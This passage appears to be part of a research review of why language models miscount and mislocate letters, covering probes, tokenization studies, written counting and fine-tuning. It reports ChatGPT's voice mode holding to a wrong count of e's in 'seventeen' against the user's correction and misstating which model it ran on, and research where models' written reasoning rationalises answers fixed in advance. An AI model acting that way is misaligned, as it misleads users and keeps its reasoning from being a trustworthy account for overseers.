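On the weaker reading of Datta and colleagues' results, the last layers add a default answer, and the evidence about the letters is too faint to overcome it. The logit of each possible answer $k$ would then be roughly the sum of two terms:

$$z_k = e_k + b_k$$

The evidence $e_k$ depends on the word and the letter, while the default $b_k$ is the same for every prompt. In the invented example, "1" beat the correct "2" by 0.8. This could happen if the evidence favoured "2" by 0.4 and the default favoured "1" by 1.2. The model would then answer "1" because the default outweighs the evidence, not because it first reached "2" and then discarded it. The paper gives a similar account, describing the last layer as amplifying simple answer strategies.

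Language models have components that could produce such a default. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that when a model is less confident, its predictions are closer to each token's overall frequency in text. In the small model Pythia 410M, some units in the last layer directly move the predictions towards or away from those frequencies. The study did not test letter questions, but a model with low confidence in a count might well fall back on a common number in this way.

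Hiraoka and Inui showed that when models spell, the next letter becomes readable in the middle layers and stays readable through the last layer, so the last layers don't block letter information in general either.

The count may also reach the end of the prompt in a form that the output step can't use. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked Qwen3-8B how many times a kind of animal occurs in a passage. Probes read the count from the hidden states almost perfectly, but the directions they used were nearly at right angles to the output lists for the digits ($u_v$ in the notation above). A count stored this way has almost no effect on which digit gets the highest score. With the logit lens, the correct number led in 41.6% of cases at layer 26, the highest of any layer, and in 38.6% after the last layer. For most prompts, then, the last layers had no leading correct answer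 to suppress.

Garcia also retrained only the output lists of the digits 1 to 9, leaving all the layers unchanged. Accuracy on a letter-counting task rose from 49.3% to 98.0% when the model had to choose among these nine digits. When any token was allowed as the answer, the best retraining reached 57.7%. With the choice limited to nine digits, the retrained lists amount to a linear probe on the final hidden state. The 98.0% result therefore shows that the last layers had not erased the count, but not that the model had been about to give the right answer.

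Several measurements could separate suppression from a default:

- On prompts where "1" is correct, a default would make "1" more probable, as it does everywhere else. Suppression of the correct answer would make it less probable.
- The logit lens could show how often the correct number leads just before the last two layers. If models compute the answer and lose it, this should happen far more than a third of the time. Datta and colleagues report average gaps, which can't show this.
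- Researchers could replace the suspected components with their average output and test the model on new, balanced prompts. If suppression is the problem, accuracy should rise from 33% towards what the probes achieve, with few correct answers spoiled. If the evidence is faint, the model should improve only a little or adopt another habit.

### Other questions, including whether a letter is present

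Counting may not be typical of questions about letters. When Acharya and colleagues asked 16 models which letter stands at a given place in a word, probes at the answer position were hardly more accurate than the models themselves. The probes were 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the three smallest models and slightly less accurate than the three largest. There is little sign that these models had the right letter available when they got such a question wrong.

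For a word's last letter, the probes were 42 points ahead in the smallest models but only about 1 point ahead in the largest, which answered almost perfectly.

Their results also suggest that later layers can help. In the second half of the network, information about the last letter built up at the answer position, and more so in larger models. Probes read the last letter less accurately at the answer position than at the word itself in Qwen3-0.6B, but more accurately in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. About 70% of the effect of asking depended on asking for the last letter specifically, and asking a different question about the word's letters added little.

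Acharya and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have looked inside models for the answer to yes-or-no questions such as "Does the word 'cat' contain the letter 'z'?" They trained one probe for all letters. A linear classifier given the word's length, its letters and the letter in question got 67.8% right. It could not do much better because it could not compare the letter in question with those in the word. Probes on the hidden states beat this score in all 16 models, and the best reached 95%, so the models must have done at least some of the matching themselves.

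Much of this happened even without a question. When the researchers replaced the question with a sentence stating only that it contains the word "cat" and the letter "a", the probes kept 92% of their advantage over the classifier, or 64% when the prompt also contained three example sentences. For the last letter, they kept 32% without the examples and none with them.

This is better evidence that models connect a letter with a word than the letter-specific counting probes are. But Acharya and colleagues don't report how often the models' own yes-or-no answers were right, so their results can't show whether a model that wrongly says yes has the correct answer in its hidden states. Nobody seems to have used the logit lens or activation patching on this question. If the last layers add a default answer here too, it is probably "yes", and it would show up as the bias $c$ in a model whose sensitivity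 $d'$ is high.

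## Is the splitting of words into tokens the cause?

Researchers disagree about how far tokenization explains these errors. Hou, Hu and Zhang describe letter counting in *SubTokenTest* as a problem rooted in tokenization. Shin and Kaneko, who found that models counted words far better than letters, also suspected tokenization. But Xu and Ma (2024) tested this explanation in *LLM The Genius Paradox* and rejected it.

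Studies disagree partly because they use different methods. Some change the tokens a model receives and test whether its answers improve. Others keep the tokens as they are and look at which words the model gets wrong.

### Giving the model separate letters

The best evidence that tokenization makes models worse at counting letters comes from *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024). The researchers couldn't change the tokenizer of GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, so they changed the text. They generated random strings made up of two letters, such as a's and b's, and asked the model how often one of them occurred. The tokenizer usually groups two to four letters into one token when they run together, but it gives each letter its own token when the letters are in quotation marks and separated by commas.

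In one condition the model answered immediately. In the other, it first wrote a running count, letter by letter. These are the percentages of correct answers for the letter "a", each from 1,000 strings:

| Letters in the string | Run together, immediate answer | Separated, immediate answer | Run together, written count | Separated, written count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 30.1 | 50.7 | 45.7 | 96.8 |
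| 20 to 30 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| 30 to 40 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 56.1 |

When the model counted in writing, separating the letters made a very large difference to its accuracy. When the letters ran together, all the errors on the longest strings were undercounts. Zhang and colleagues think the model missed letters inside tokens such as "abaa".

When the model had to answer immediately, separating the letters helped with short strings but hardly at all with longer ones. The gains were somewhat larger for "b", "e" and "z", but the model never scored above 18% on the longest strings when it answered immediately. Tokenization can't explain the errors that remain when every letter has its own token.

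Tokenization also cannot explain why some letters are harder to count than others. In strings of 80 to 100 separated letters, the model counted "z" correctly 61.6% of the time but "e" only 51.9%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the embeddings of common letters carry more unrelated information, which interferes with counting.

The experiment also differs from the original puzzle. "Abaa" is not a word, and a model has had little chance to learn which letters it contains. So the results show what happens when a model doesn't know the letters in its tokens, whereas the puzzle is about words it can spell.

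Xu and Ma tested GPT-4o and eight freely available models with 7 to 16 billion parameters on 500 real words chosen at random. For the freely available models, they bypassed the tokenizer and split the word in question into single-letter tokens, leaving the rest of the question tokenized as usual. The models did about as well as before, or worse. Xu and Ma also tried putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, but none of these changes helped every model. They concluded that tokenization is not the cause.

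That conclusion is too strong, because a change that doesn't help every model may still help some. Single-letter tokens without spaces are also unusual input, since a tokenizer would normally have merged them. Yang and colleagues found that models reassemble such letters into words internally, so they can handle this input to some extent, but it may still put them at a disadvantage. Uzan and Pinter similarly object to inserted separators because these make the text longer and less like the model's training data.

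The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If a model has already learned the letters of ordinary words, separating them adds little information, whereas separating the letters of "abaa" may give it new information. Separating the letters was not enough to make immediate answers reliable in either study.

Xu and Ma also tested whether models lack practice with letters by giving them film reviews with the words broken up into letters and asking whether each review was positive. The models did only slightly worse than with normal text. This shows that they can get from letters to a word, but a question about the letters in "strawberry" requires getting from a word to its letters.

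### Which words go wrong

If the main problem were that tokens hide a word's letters, we might expect errors to depend on how the tokenizer splits the word. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, looked for such patterns in 10,000 English words. They asked eight models to list every letter in a word with its count, and marked the answer wrong if any count was off. GPT-4o did best, getting 17% of words wrong, while most of the models got more than half wrong.

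The researchers then calculated rank correlations between errors and several properties of the words. A correlation of 0 means no consistent relationship, and 1 means that errors always increase as the property increases.

| Property of the word | Correlation with errors, lowest to highest of eight models |
|---|---|
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| How common its tokens are, on average | −0.15 to −0.08 |
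| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of letters minus number of different letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

The last property measures repetition. It is 4 for "unbelievable", which has twelve letters but only eight different ones. Repetition had the strongest relationship with errors in most of the models, and the number of tokens had a much weaker one.

Length affects scores partly because a word is marked right only if the model gets every letter's count right. If a model got each letter's count right 95% of the time, regardless of the word's length and independently of the other letters, it would get 81% of words with four different letters right but 60% of words with ten.

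A more direct comparison used letters that occur exactly twice in a word. Sometimes both are in the same token, like the r's in "berry", and sometimes they are in different tokens. The models made errors about equally often in both cases. Fu and colleagues conclude that models recognize letters but have trouble counting them, and that tokenization is not the main problem. The comparison shows that it matters little whether the two letters share a token. But the letters were inside tokens in both cases, so it doesn't show whether models would do better if they received each letter separately.

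The models also rarely listed letters that weren't in the word. We would expect this from good spellers, because a model that lists letters with their counts writes each letter before its count, which is closer to spelling than to answering a yes-or-no question. The result therefore need not contradict the many false alarms that Xiong and colleagues found. The prompt's worked example for "strawberry" mistakenly left out the "t", but that is unlikely to explain why repeated letters were so much harder.

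### Four tasks on 175,000 strings

Uzan and Pinter built CharBench to settle the dispute with far more data. They took 175,000 strings from a collection of training text, with equal numbers of each length from 4 to 10 characters. They asked models how often a character occurs, how many different characters there are, and where a given character first and last occurs. The prompt told the models to answer with only a number. These are the percentages of correct answers:

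| Model | How often a character occurs | Number of different characters | First position | Last position | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 63.1 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5 | 47.3 | 42.9 | 27.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | 52.1 | 29.0 | 20.7 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 38.7 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.2 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 41.0 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9 | 43.1 | 34.1 | 20.7 | 40.0 |
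| Mistral 7B | 71.7 | 30.6 | 20.8 | 15.9 | 34.7 |
| Average | 77.3 | 48.0 | 43.6 | 32.4 | 50.3 |

They then correlated whether the models answered correctly with properties of the strings. For letter-counting questions, the average correlation with the number of tokens was −0.05, close to zero. The correlation with the letter's true count was −0.31, so the models did worse when a letter occurred more often.

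Tokenization mattered more for letter-position questions. Accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer, with an average correlation of −0.23 for the first occurrence and −0.15 for the last. For GPT-4o, the best model, the length of this token predicted accuracy better than any other measured property, including the length of the whole string. This makes sense because locating a letter requires both its place within the token and the number of letters before that token.

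These correlations may look tiny, but they can correspond to noticeable differences in accuracy. If a model is right in a share $p$ of cases and the correlation is $r$, the best straight-line estimate of the change in accuracy is

$$\text{change per standard deviation} = r\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

For GPT-4o and first positions, $r$ is −0.245 and $p$ is 0.647, so accuracy drops by about 12 percentage points when the token is longer by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. For letter counting, accuracy changes by only 0.3 points when the number of tokens differs by one standard deviation.

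### What these correlations can't show

The main limitation is that every string in CharBench reached the models through a tokenizer. The weak correlation between errors and the number of tokens therefore can't show how the models would perform if they received individual letters.

A correlation near zero could also be the sum of two opposite effects. In strings of the same length, more tokens means shorter tokens, which should make the letters easier to identify. But strings with more tokens are often longer or rarer, which might make their letters harder to identify.

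The position results don't isolate the effect of token length, because long tokens occur mainly in long strings, and a letter in a long token may also be further from the start. GPT-4o's correlation with string length was weaker (−0.14 for first positions), so string length alone probably doesn't explain the effect. But separate correlations can't fully distinguish the effect of token length from that of string length.

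A correlation is weak evidence of how a model handles letters if the model is mostly guessing. When the task was to find a letter's last position in a string, the length of the token made almost no difference to how well GPT-3.5 or Mistral 7B did. GPT-3.5 did much better when the letter was near the end of the string, as a model would if it usually guessed a late position. Uzan and Pinter report that models tended to give positions that were too late on this task.

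### What a model would score by always answering "1"

Counting letters is by far the easiest task in CharBench. Even Mistral 7B gets 71.7%, although Datta and colleagues found that small models did barely better than chance on balanced counting questions. Uzan and Pinter suspect that developers fixed this weakness after the strawberry question became famous in 2024. But the older GPT-3.5 scored 79.1%, so such a fix can't be the whole explanation.

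A simpler reason may be that most letters occur only once in a word, so always answering "1" would earn a high score. The CharBench paper doesn't report the share of questions whose answer is 1, but the similar questions in Xu and Ma give an idea of its size. They picked a random letter from each of their 500 words, and it occurred 1.22 times on average. If $s$ is the share of words in which it occurred once, the others must have had a count of at least 2, so

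$$1.22 \ge s + 2(1-s), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad s \ge 0.78$$

So always answering "1" would have scored at least 78% on their questions. GPT-4o scored 82.4%, and the other eight models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. Llama 3 8B scored 34.6%, so it must have been wrong about more than half of the letters that occur only once. For instance, it answered that "confusable" has two a's.

The strings in CharBench are shorter on average than these words, and its questions treat capital and small letters as different characters, so repeated letters should be rarer. If Uzan and Pinter also picked letters from the string at random, always answering "1" would probably score about 80% or more. The seven models' average of 77.3% would then be no better than that, and at most three of them would beat it.

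No single answer does nearly as well for positions. Always giving the same early position scores about 16% if a letter is equally likely to be anywhere in the string. Counting may therefore look easiest only because it is the easiest to guess. With the same correction for guessing as before, but baselines of 80% for counting and 16% for positions, GPT-4o scores 47% for counting, 58% for first positions and 56% for last positions.

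None of the seven models answers "1" every time. If the true count were 1 in 80% of questions, 2 in 17% and 3 in 3%, a model that always answered "1" would have a correlation of about −0.94 between answering correctly and the true count. The strongest correlation in CharBench was −0.53, for Mistral 7B. Uzan and Pinter also found that different models made counting errors on different questions, whereas models that always gave the same fixed answer as each other would fail on the same ones.

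Still, a partial preference for "1" would explain why models tended to undercount and why Mistral 7B beat Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times its size, at counting but at nothing else. It would also weaken the evidence that tokenization isn't the cause. When a model answers "1" out of preference, whether it is right depends on the true count, not on how many tokens the word has. Accuracy could therefore show the same weak correlation with the number of tokens even if tokenization does make letters hard to identify.

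The wording of a question can also matter a great deal. When Xu and Ma rephrased the counting question, Llama 3 8B scored between 24.6% and 55.4% on the same 500 words. The word was in quotation marks each time, so its tokens should have been the same. But the models could write freely, and some wordings may have led Llama to spell the word out first.

Xu and Ma also asked yes-or-no questions about whether a short string of letters occurs in a word, such as "raw" in "strawberry". For half of the questions they changed one letter, as in "rae", so that the answer was no. Llama 3 8B answered that "Elvp" is part of "Elvis". GPT-4o got 87.4% of the questions right, and the other models got between 50.3% and 73.0%. Guessing would score 50%.

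Versions of these models with extra training in mathematics did no better. Models trained on computer code also failed when they answered in words, but solved the tasks when the researchers asked them to write a short program and then ran it. The program compares the actual characters, so the model doesn't need to know which letters its tokens contain.

### Letters that models must learn and letters they fail to use

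Tokenization is the cause in one sense, since it certainly makes letters something a model has to learn. This explains why GPT-4o mini lost count in strings such as "abaab", and probably why letters in long tokens are harder to locate.

Another claim is that tokenization explains why a model fails to use letters it has learned, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Tokens hide the letters just as much when a model spells a word correctly. Giving models separate letters didn't help with the words Xu and Ma tested, and GPT-4o mini still failed on about half of the short strings when it had to answer immediately.

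Tokenization could still contribute indirectly. A model that reads tokens has to retrieve a word's letters, and it may have learned to do so mainly while spelling. A model that received the letters from the start of its training might never develop this weakness. Comparing tokenized models with otherwise similar models that read bytes could test this, which correlations among tokenized words can't do.

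## Why does writing the letters out usually help, and when does it fail?

Even with the letters separated, GPT-4o mini correctly counted the a's in Zhang and colleagues' short strings only 50.7% of the time when it answered immediately, compared with 96.8% when it first wrote a running count. The running count reduced how much the model had to work out in a single forward pass.

### "Strawberry" in one pass and in many

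To spell "strawberry", a model has to find only one letter per pass. When it reaches the fourth letter, its input already contains s, t and r, and it only has to make the next letter probable:

$$P(w_4 = \text{a} \mid \text{strawberry}, \text{s}, \text{t}, \text{r})$$

The written letters mark the model's place in the word and narrow down what can come next.

An immediate answer to "How many r's are in strawberry?" requires the whole sum at once:

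$$N(\text{strawberry}, \text{r}) = [w_1 = \text{r}] + [w_2 = \text{r}] + \dots + [w_{10} = \text{r}] = 3$$

Each bracket is 1 if the letter is an r and 0 otherwise. If the model really computes this sum, a single pass has to do four things:

1. Retrieve ten letters from one token, with no written letters as a guide.
2. Compare each letter with r.
3. Add up the matches.
4. Bring the total to the final position and make it probable enough to beat any default answer that the last layers favour.

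Each step needs the result of the one before, and each layer runs only once per pass. When LLaMA3-8B spelled words, Hiraoka and Inui could read the next letter reliably only from about 45% of the way through the layers onward. If counting depends on the same retrieval, the other three steps have to fit into the remaining layers. A longer word has more letters to add up in the same number of layers.

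An immediate answer is still possible, because a layer can process many things in parallel. Some recent models can tell whether a word contains a given letter almost perfectly without writing anything first.

A written count breaks the sum into small steps:

$$n_0 = 0, \qquad n_i = n_{i-1} + [w_i = \text{r}]$$

| Letter written | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
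| r's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each step needs only one letter and the previous number, both of which are in the text. At the end, the model only has to copy the last number. This takes at least twenty passes, one for each letter and one for each number.

A model that spells the word and then immediately states the total gets only part of the benefit, because it still has to compare the letters and add up the matches in one pass. GPT-4o mini was in much the same position when it scored 50.7%.

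Running counts go wrong too, especially long ones. If a model handles each letter correctly with probability $p$ and any slip makes the final count wrong, GPT-4o mini's 96.8% accuracy on strings of 10 to 20 letters implies a $p$ of about 0.998, since $0.998^{15} \approx 0.97$. At that rate, it should have counted correctly in about 93% of the strings with 30 to 40 letters, but it did so in 56.1%, so slips per letter became more frequent as the strings got longer. Most English words are too short for this to matter much.

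### Spelled-out words

Xiong and colleagues inserted spaces at random into words in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, so that "information" became "in for mation" or, with every letter separated, "i n f o r m a t i o n". From layer 13 on, the fully separated form had a hidden state closer to that of the normal word than the partly split forms did, possibly because pieces such as "for" suggest other words and single letters don't.

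The researchers read this as a sign that the model strongly connects a word with its spelling. But like Xu and Ma's test with film reviews, the comparison only shows that the model can get from the letters to the word, not from the word to its letters.

A second measurement used a task closer to the problem, for example removing the "f" from "information", where the correct answer starts with the token "in". Across 1,000 words, spelling the word out in the prompt raised the probability of the correct first token by a median of 143%, to about 2.4 times its original value. Xiong and colleagues don't give the starting values, so this could mean a rise from 30% to 73% or from 1% to 2.4%.

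We also can't infer much about the rest of the answer from the first token. A model that copied "information" unchanged would probably begin with the single token for the whole word. A higher probability for "in" suggests that the model is less likely to copy the word, but it could still remove the wrong letter.

Xiong and colleagues then built a method that makes a model spell the word itself. To add an "a" after every "e" in "hello", the model works in three stages:

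1. It writes the word as separate letters: h e l l o.
2. It edits the list: h e a l l o.
3. It joins the letters again: "heallo".

They compared this with three other prompts on the 1,000 most common English words. The table shows the percentage of letter insertions each model got right.

| Model | One worked example | Four worked examples | Ordinary written reasoning | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
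| GPT-3.5 | 15.9 | 16.2 | 5.0 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.2 | 40.4 | 46.2 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0 | 7.1 | 12.4 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.1 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 51.0 |

The three stages helped every model a lot. They also helped with deleting and replacing letters, though GPT-3.5 had less room to improve on those tasks. It already deleted letters correctly 87.5% of the time with one example, and the three stages raised this to 94.8%.

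Ordinary written reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's score, but the other three models did somewhat better with it than with one example. The prompt for written reasoning included an instruction to work step by step, but no instruction to separate the letters and no worked example. The large gap between the last two columns suggests that working step by step is of limited use unless the steps contain the letters.

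Spelling out the word may not account for all of the improvement, since the method also gives the model a procedure to follow. Keeping the same three stages but leaving the word unseparated in the first would show how much the letters contribute, but Xiong and colleagues varied only the number of worked examples.

The paper reports accuracy after each stage. With no examples, accuracy was 99.3% for separating the letters, 89.6% for editing them and 63.6% for joining them again. Two examples raised these figures only slightly, to 99.7%, 93.7% and 68.5%. The paper doesn't name the model behind these numbers, but it can't be GPT-3.5, whose final scores were all close to 90% or higher. The model made almost no errors when separating the letters. It had the most trouble joining them again after an edit, which no question about letter presence or letter counts requires.

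Xiong and colleagues describe two common kinds of error. In the first, the model tends to turn a result back into a real word, which fits the low score for joining letters. In the second, the model handles the first occurrence of a letter but misses later ones. When asked to replace every "a" in "data" with "x", it wrote "dxta" instead of "dxtx". The same error would make a model undercount repeated letters, which Fu and colleagues found were the hardest to count.

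### From words to keystrokes and back

Hou and colleagues used a typing task to test both directions, from words to letters and from letters to words. In one half, the model has to show how a word grows as someone types it, so for "perfect" it writes "p", "pe", "per" and so on up to the whole word. In the other half, the model receives a typing log that includes mistakes and backspaces, and has to give the final text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the average number of tokens each model wrote.

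| Model | Word to keystrokes | Keystrokes to text | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 94 | 2,102 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 0 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 100 | 1,011 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 13 | 0 | 1,623 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42 | 0 | 2,311 |

DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 could all turn words into keystrokes. This task suits a model that produces one token at a time, because each new entry repeats the previous one and adds a letter. Only DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, the only two of these that write long reasoning before they answer, could turn keystrokes back into words, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote about a hundred times as many tokens on this as DeepSeek-V3.

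The reverse task also requires models to apply the backspaces, so the other models' zeros don't show that they were unable to join letters into words. Suppose the log contains "chixna", three backspaces and "na". The result is "china", but a model can't produce it by copying letters from left to right, because whether to keep the x depends on backspaces that come later in the log. A model that answers immediately has to work out all the deletions while it produces the letters. A log without mistakes would test only whether a model can join letters.

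Long answers were not enough either. The last model in the table is a version of Qwen 2.5 32B that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. It wrote more than DeepSeek-R1 but never recovered the final text. The ordinary Qwen 2.5 32B did badly even on the easier half, although it had spelled English words well in *EXECUTE*. It probably had trouble with the required format as well as the letters.

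### How much writing is enough?

DeepSeek-R1 differs from DeepSeek-V3 in its training as well as in how much it writes. OpenAI's o4-mini allows a fairer comparison, because users can set the same model to reason more or less. On the keystroke tasks, Hou and colleagues found that the low setting reduced its output from 1,997 tokens to 676, while its score fell only from 97% to 95%. They take this as a sign that the model had been writing more than it needed. But 676 tokens is still about thirty times what DeepSeek-V3 wrote, and is more than enough to go through a word letter by letter.

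Scores on other tasks fell much more. One task was to read a board of Gomoku, a game won by getting five stones in a row. The model received the board as 15 lines of 15 letters, which tokenizers merge into larger pieces. On the low setting, o4-mini's score for finding diagonal rows fell from 97% to 42%. On another task, restoring text in which similar-looking characters had replaced some letters, its score fell from 47% to 20%. The more characters a task involves, the more a model has to write to deal with each one separately.

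A model can also write for too long. Hou and colleagues made a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reason for a fixed number of tokens, from 256 to 16,384. They added the word "Wait" if it tried to finish early and cut it off if it reached the limit. The model had to convert biological sequences of 20 units by fixed rules, such as replacing each letter of a DNA strand with its partner.

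The answers got closer to the correct ones as the token budget grew, then levelled off between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. Above 2,048 tokens, the answers got worse, and the model began to make mistakes while rechecking its work.

This may be weak evidence about how long a capable model should think about the letters in a word. The score measured how similar an answer was to the correct sequence, not whether the answer was right, and in the main test the same model didn't get a single biological sequence exactly right. Repeated "Wait" prompts are also an unusual way to make a model think for longer. But large models can think for too long as well. DeepSeek-R1 once used more than 12,000 tokens to split up a single row of a Gomoku board.

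### Right letters, wrong answer

In the cases so far, models failed because they wrote too little, lost track or had to build an unfamiliar word. A stranger failure appears in the "hello" transcript that Xiong and colleagues published, where Llama 3.1 8B answered yes, then correctly rejected every letter, and still ended with yes. Its first list had the letters in the wrong order (h, e, l, o, l), but its numbered check corrected the order.

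In a second transcript from the same family of models, the model writes out the letters before giving an answer. Aviss (2025), in *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to count the r's in "strawberry" step by step. The model wrote S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, said it saw one r, and then gave the total as two.

Aviss also ran a modified version of the model, with the same parameters, that carries part of its internal state over from one token to the next. This version wrote a number beside each letter and correctly answered three, but it had mistakenly given the "S" a 1, so its numbers add up to four. Aviss suggests that the model corrected the error internally. It could equally have reached "three" without using the numbers. With a different setting, it listed "R, R, R, Y" as the r's and answered four, matching the length of its list. With only one transcript for each version,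 chance differences are hard to rule out.

In the most public case, from September 2026, a content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen" (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*). There are four, in places 2, 4, 7 and 8. In the video, ChatGPT said three, spelled the word aloud correctly, and said three again. Husk objected several times and pointed out that it had just spelled out four e's. ChatGPT eventually replied "Alright", but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it said no.

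ChatGPT had also told Husk that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to stronger models but hadn't done so here. The GPT-Live series had launched only about two months earlier, in July (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release*). OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes handing over harder reasoning as a feature of the model. When Husk asked why a user's objection didn't trigger a handover, the employee called the question a "good point".

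The video is therefore poor evidence about GPT-6. It is also harder to interpret than the written transcripts, because a voice model may not process its own spoken letters the same way as written ones.

### Does the model stick to its answer or fail to read its letters?

One explanation for these failures is that once the model has answered "yes", its later text tends to agree with that answer, whatever the letters show. Another is that the model doesn't properly use the letters it has written. If the first explanation accounts for all the failures, the model should be right when it spells the word before answering. If the second is correct, the model should also fail when it checks the letters one at a time.

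In the "hello" transcript, Llama got all five checks right, which is evidence against a general inability to read the letters. But each check concerned a letter that the model had named a few words earlier. Only the conclusion required it to use all five results.

In the "strawberry" transcript, the model hadn't yet given an answer, which counts against the explanation that it was sticking to one it had already written. But it might already have settled on "two" internally. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso looked for such hidden commitments in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026). They tested five models on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Just before the written reasoning began, they used a probe to predict the model's final answer.

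These results are for Gemma 2 9B, which Xiong and colleagues also used. The last column gives the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Correct without reasoning (%) | Correct with reasoning (%) | Probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
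| Judging sports sentences | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

On tasks where reasoning didn't improve the model's accuracy, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model started writing. The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Probe scores on logical deduction were also low for the other four models, between 0.69 and 0.78.

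To test whether this early signal affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took the average hidden state before "yes" answers and subtracted the average before "no" answers. They then added a multiple of this difference, $s$, to the hidden states while the model was writing:

$$s = \bar{h}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no}}, \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha s$$

This often reversed correct answers, and more often than pushes of the same size in random directions did. Sometimes the model then invented a reason for its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, it stated only true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In the "hello" transcript, the model likewise made five correct checks and then drew a conclusion that contradicted them.

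The resemblance makes commitment a plausible explanation for "hello", but in the experiment the researchers kept pushing the model towards one answer the whole time it was writing. In the transcript, only the model's own "yes" and whatever had produced it could push it that way.

Other results from the same study suggest that models do use the reasoning they write. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. When they replaced it with three dots, most models rarely changed their answers, but Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers about sports. An answer can therefore depend on the written reasoning even if it could be read before the model wrote that reasoning.

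*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers compared what a probe could read from the hidden states with what another language model could tell from the written reasoning so far. On questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often identify the final answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became clear in its hidden states and in its text at about the same rate. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe could identify even the recall answers only later.

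Neither study tested questions about letters. If the findings carry over to such questions, spelling a word out should help a model that can't answer otherwise, unless it has already settled on a wrong answer. A model that can answer without spelling the word will often write the letters only to justify an answer it already has.

There is also a simpler explanation for the errors on "strawberry" and "seventeen" than misreading the letters or sticking to an earlier answer. In both cases, the model spelled the word and then gave a total without writing a running count, so it still had to count in one step. GPT-4o mini often failed at this even when the letters were perfectly separated. The earlier answer may have made matters worse for "seventeen", since ChatGPT repeated a total it had already given.

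This explanation fits "hello" less well, because the model had already written down all five comparisons, and all were negative. The early "yes" is the more likely cause of that error. Researchers could test this by deleting the "yes" from the transcript, or changing it to "no", and letting the model continue from the same five checks. If it then concluded that "hello" has no "a", the model could use the letters all along, and the early answer had prevented it from doing so.

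## Can training or a different input close the gap?

Writing the letters out gets around a model's weakness without changing the model. Other researchers have tried to remove the weakness by giving models practice with letters or by changing the input. These attempts also test what causes it. Training on the questions should be enough if models only lack practice, and supplying the letters should be enough if the only problem is that the input lacks them.

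### Practice with counting

Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. They showed it 7,790 words with the number of r's in each and then tested it on a second set of 7,790 words. They did the same with "a" and with "m", and tested each version on all three letters. The table gives the percentage of wrong counts.

| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
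|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

The practice clearly carried over to new words. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learns how many r's each token contains and can then add them up for any word made of those tokens.

Training on "r" also removed most of the errors on "m", which a list of r's per token can't explain. The researchers conclude that the model learned to count letters in general, at least to some extent. That doesn't explain the "a" column, where training on "r" or "m" brought no improvement.

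The model may simply have learned what answers to expect. Most English words have no "m" and at most one "r", so practice with either letter would teach the model to prefer small numbers. This would help much less with "a", which is more common and more often repeated. We can't rule this out without a breakdown of the errors by the true count. The researchers also didn't check whether the fine-tuned models had improved at yes-or-no questions or at finding a letter's position.

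### Why ordinary text teaches so little

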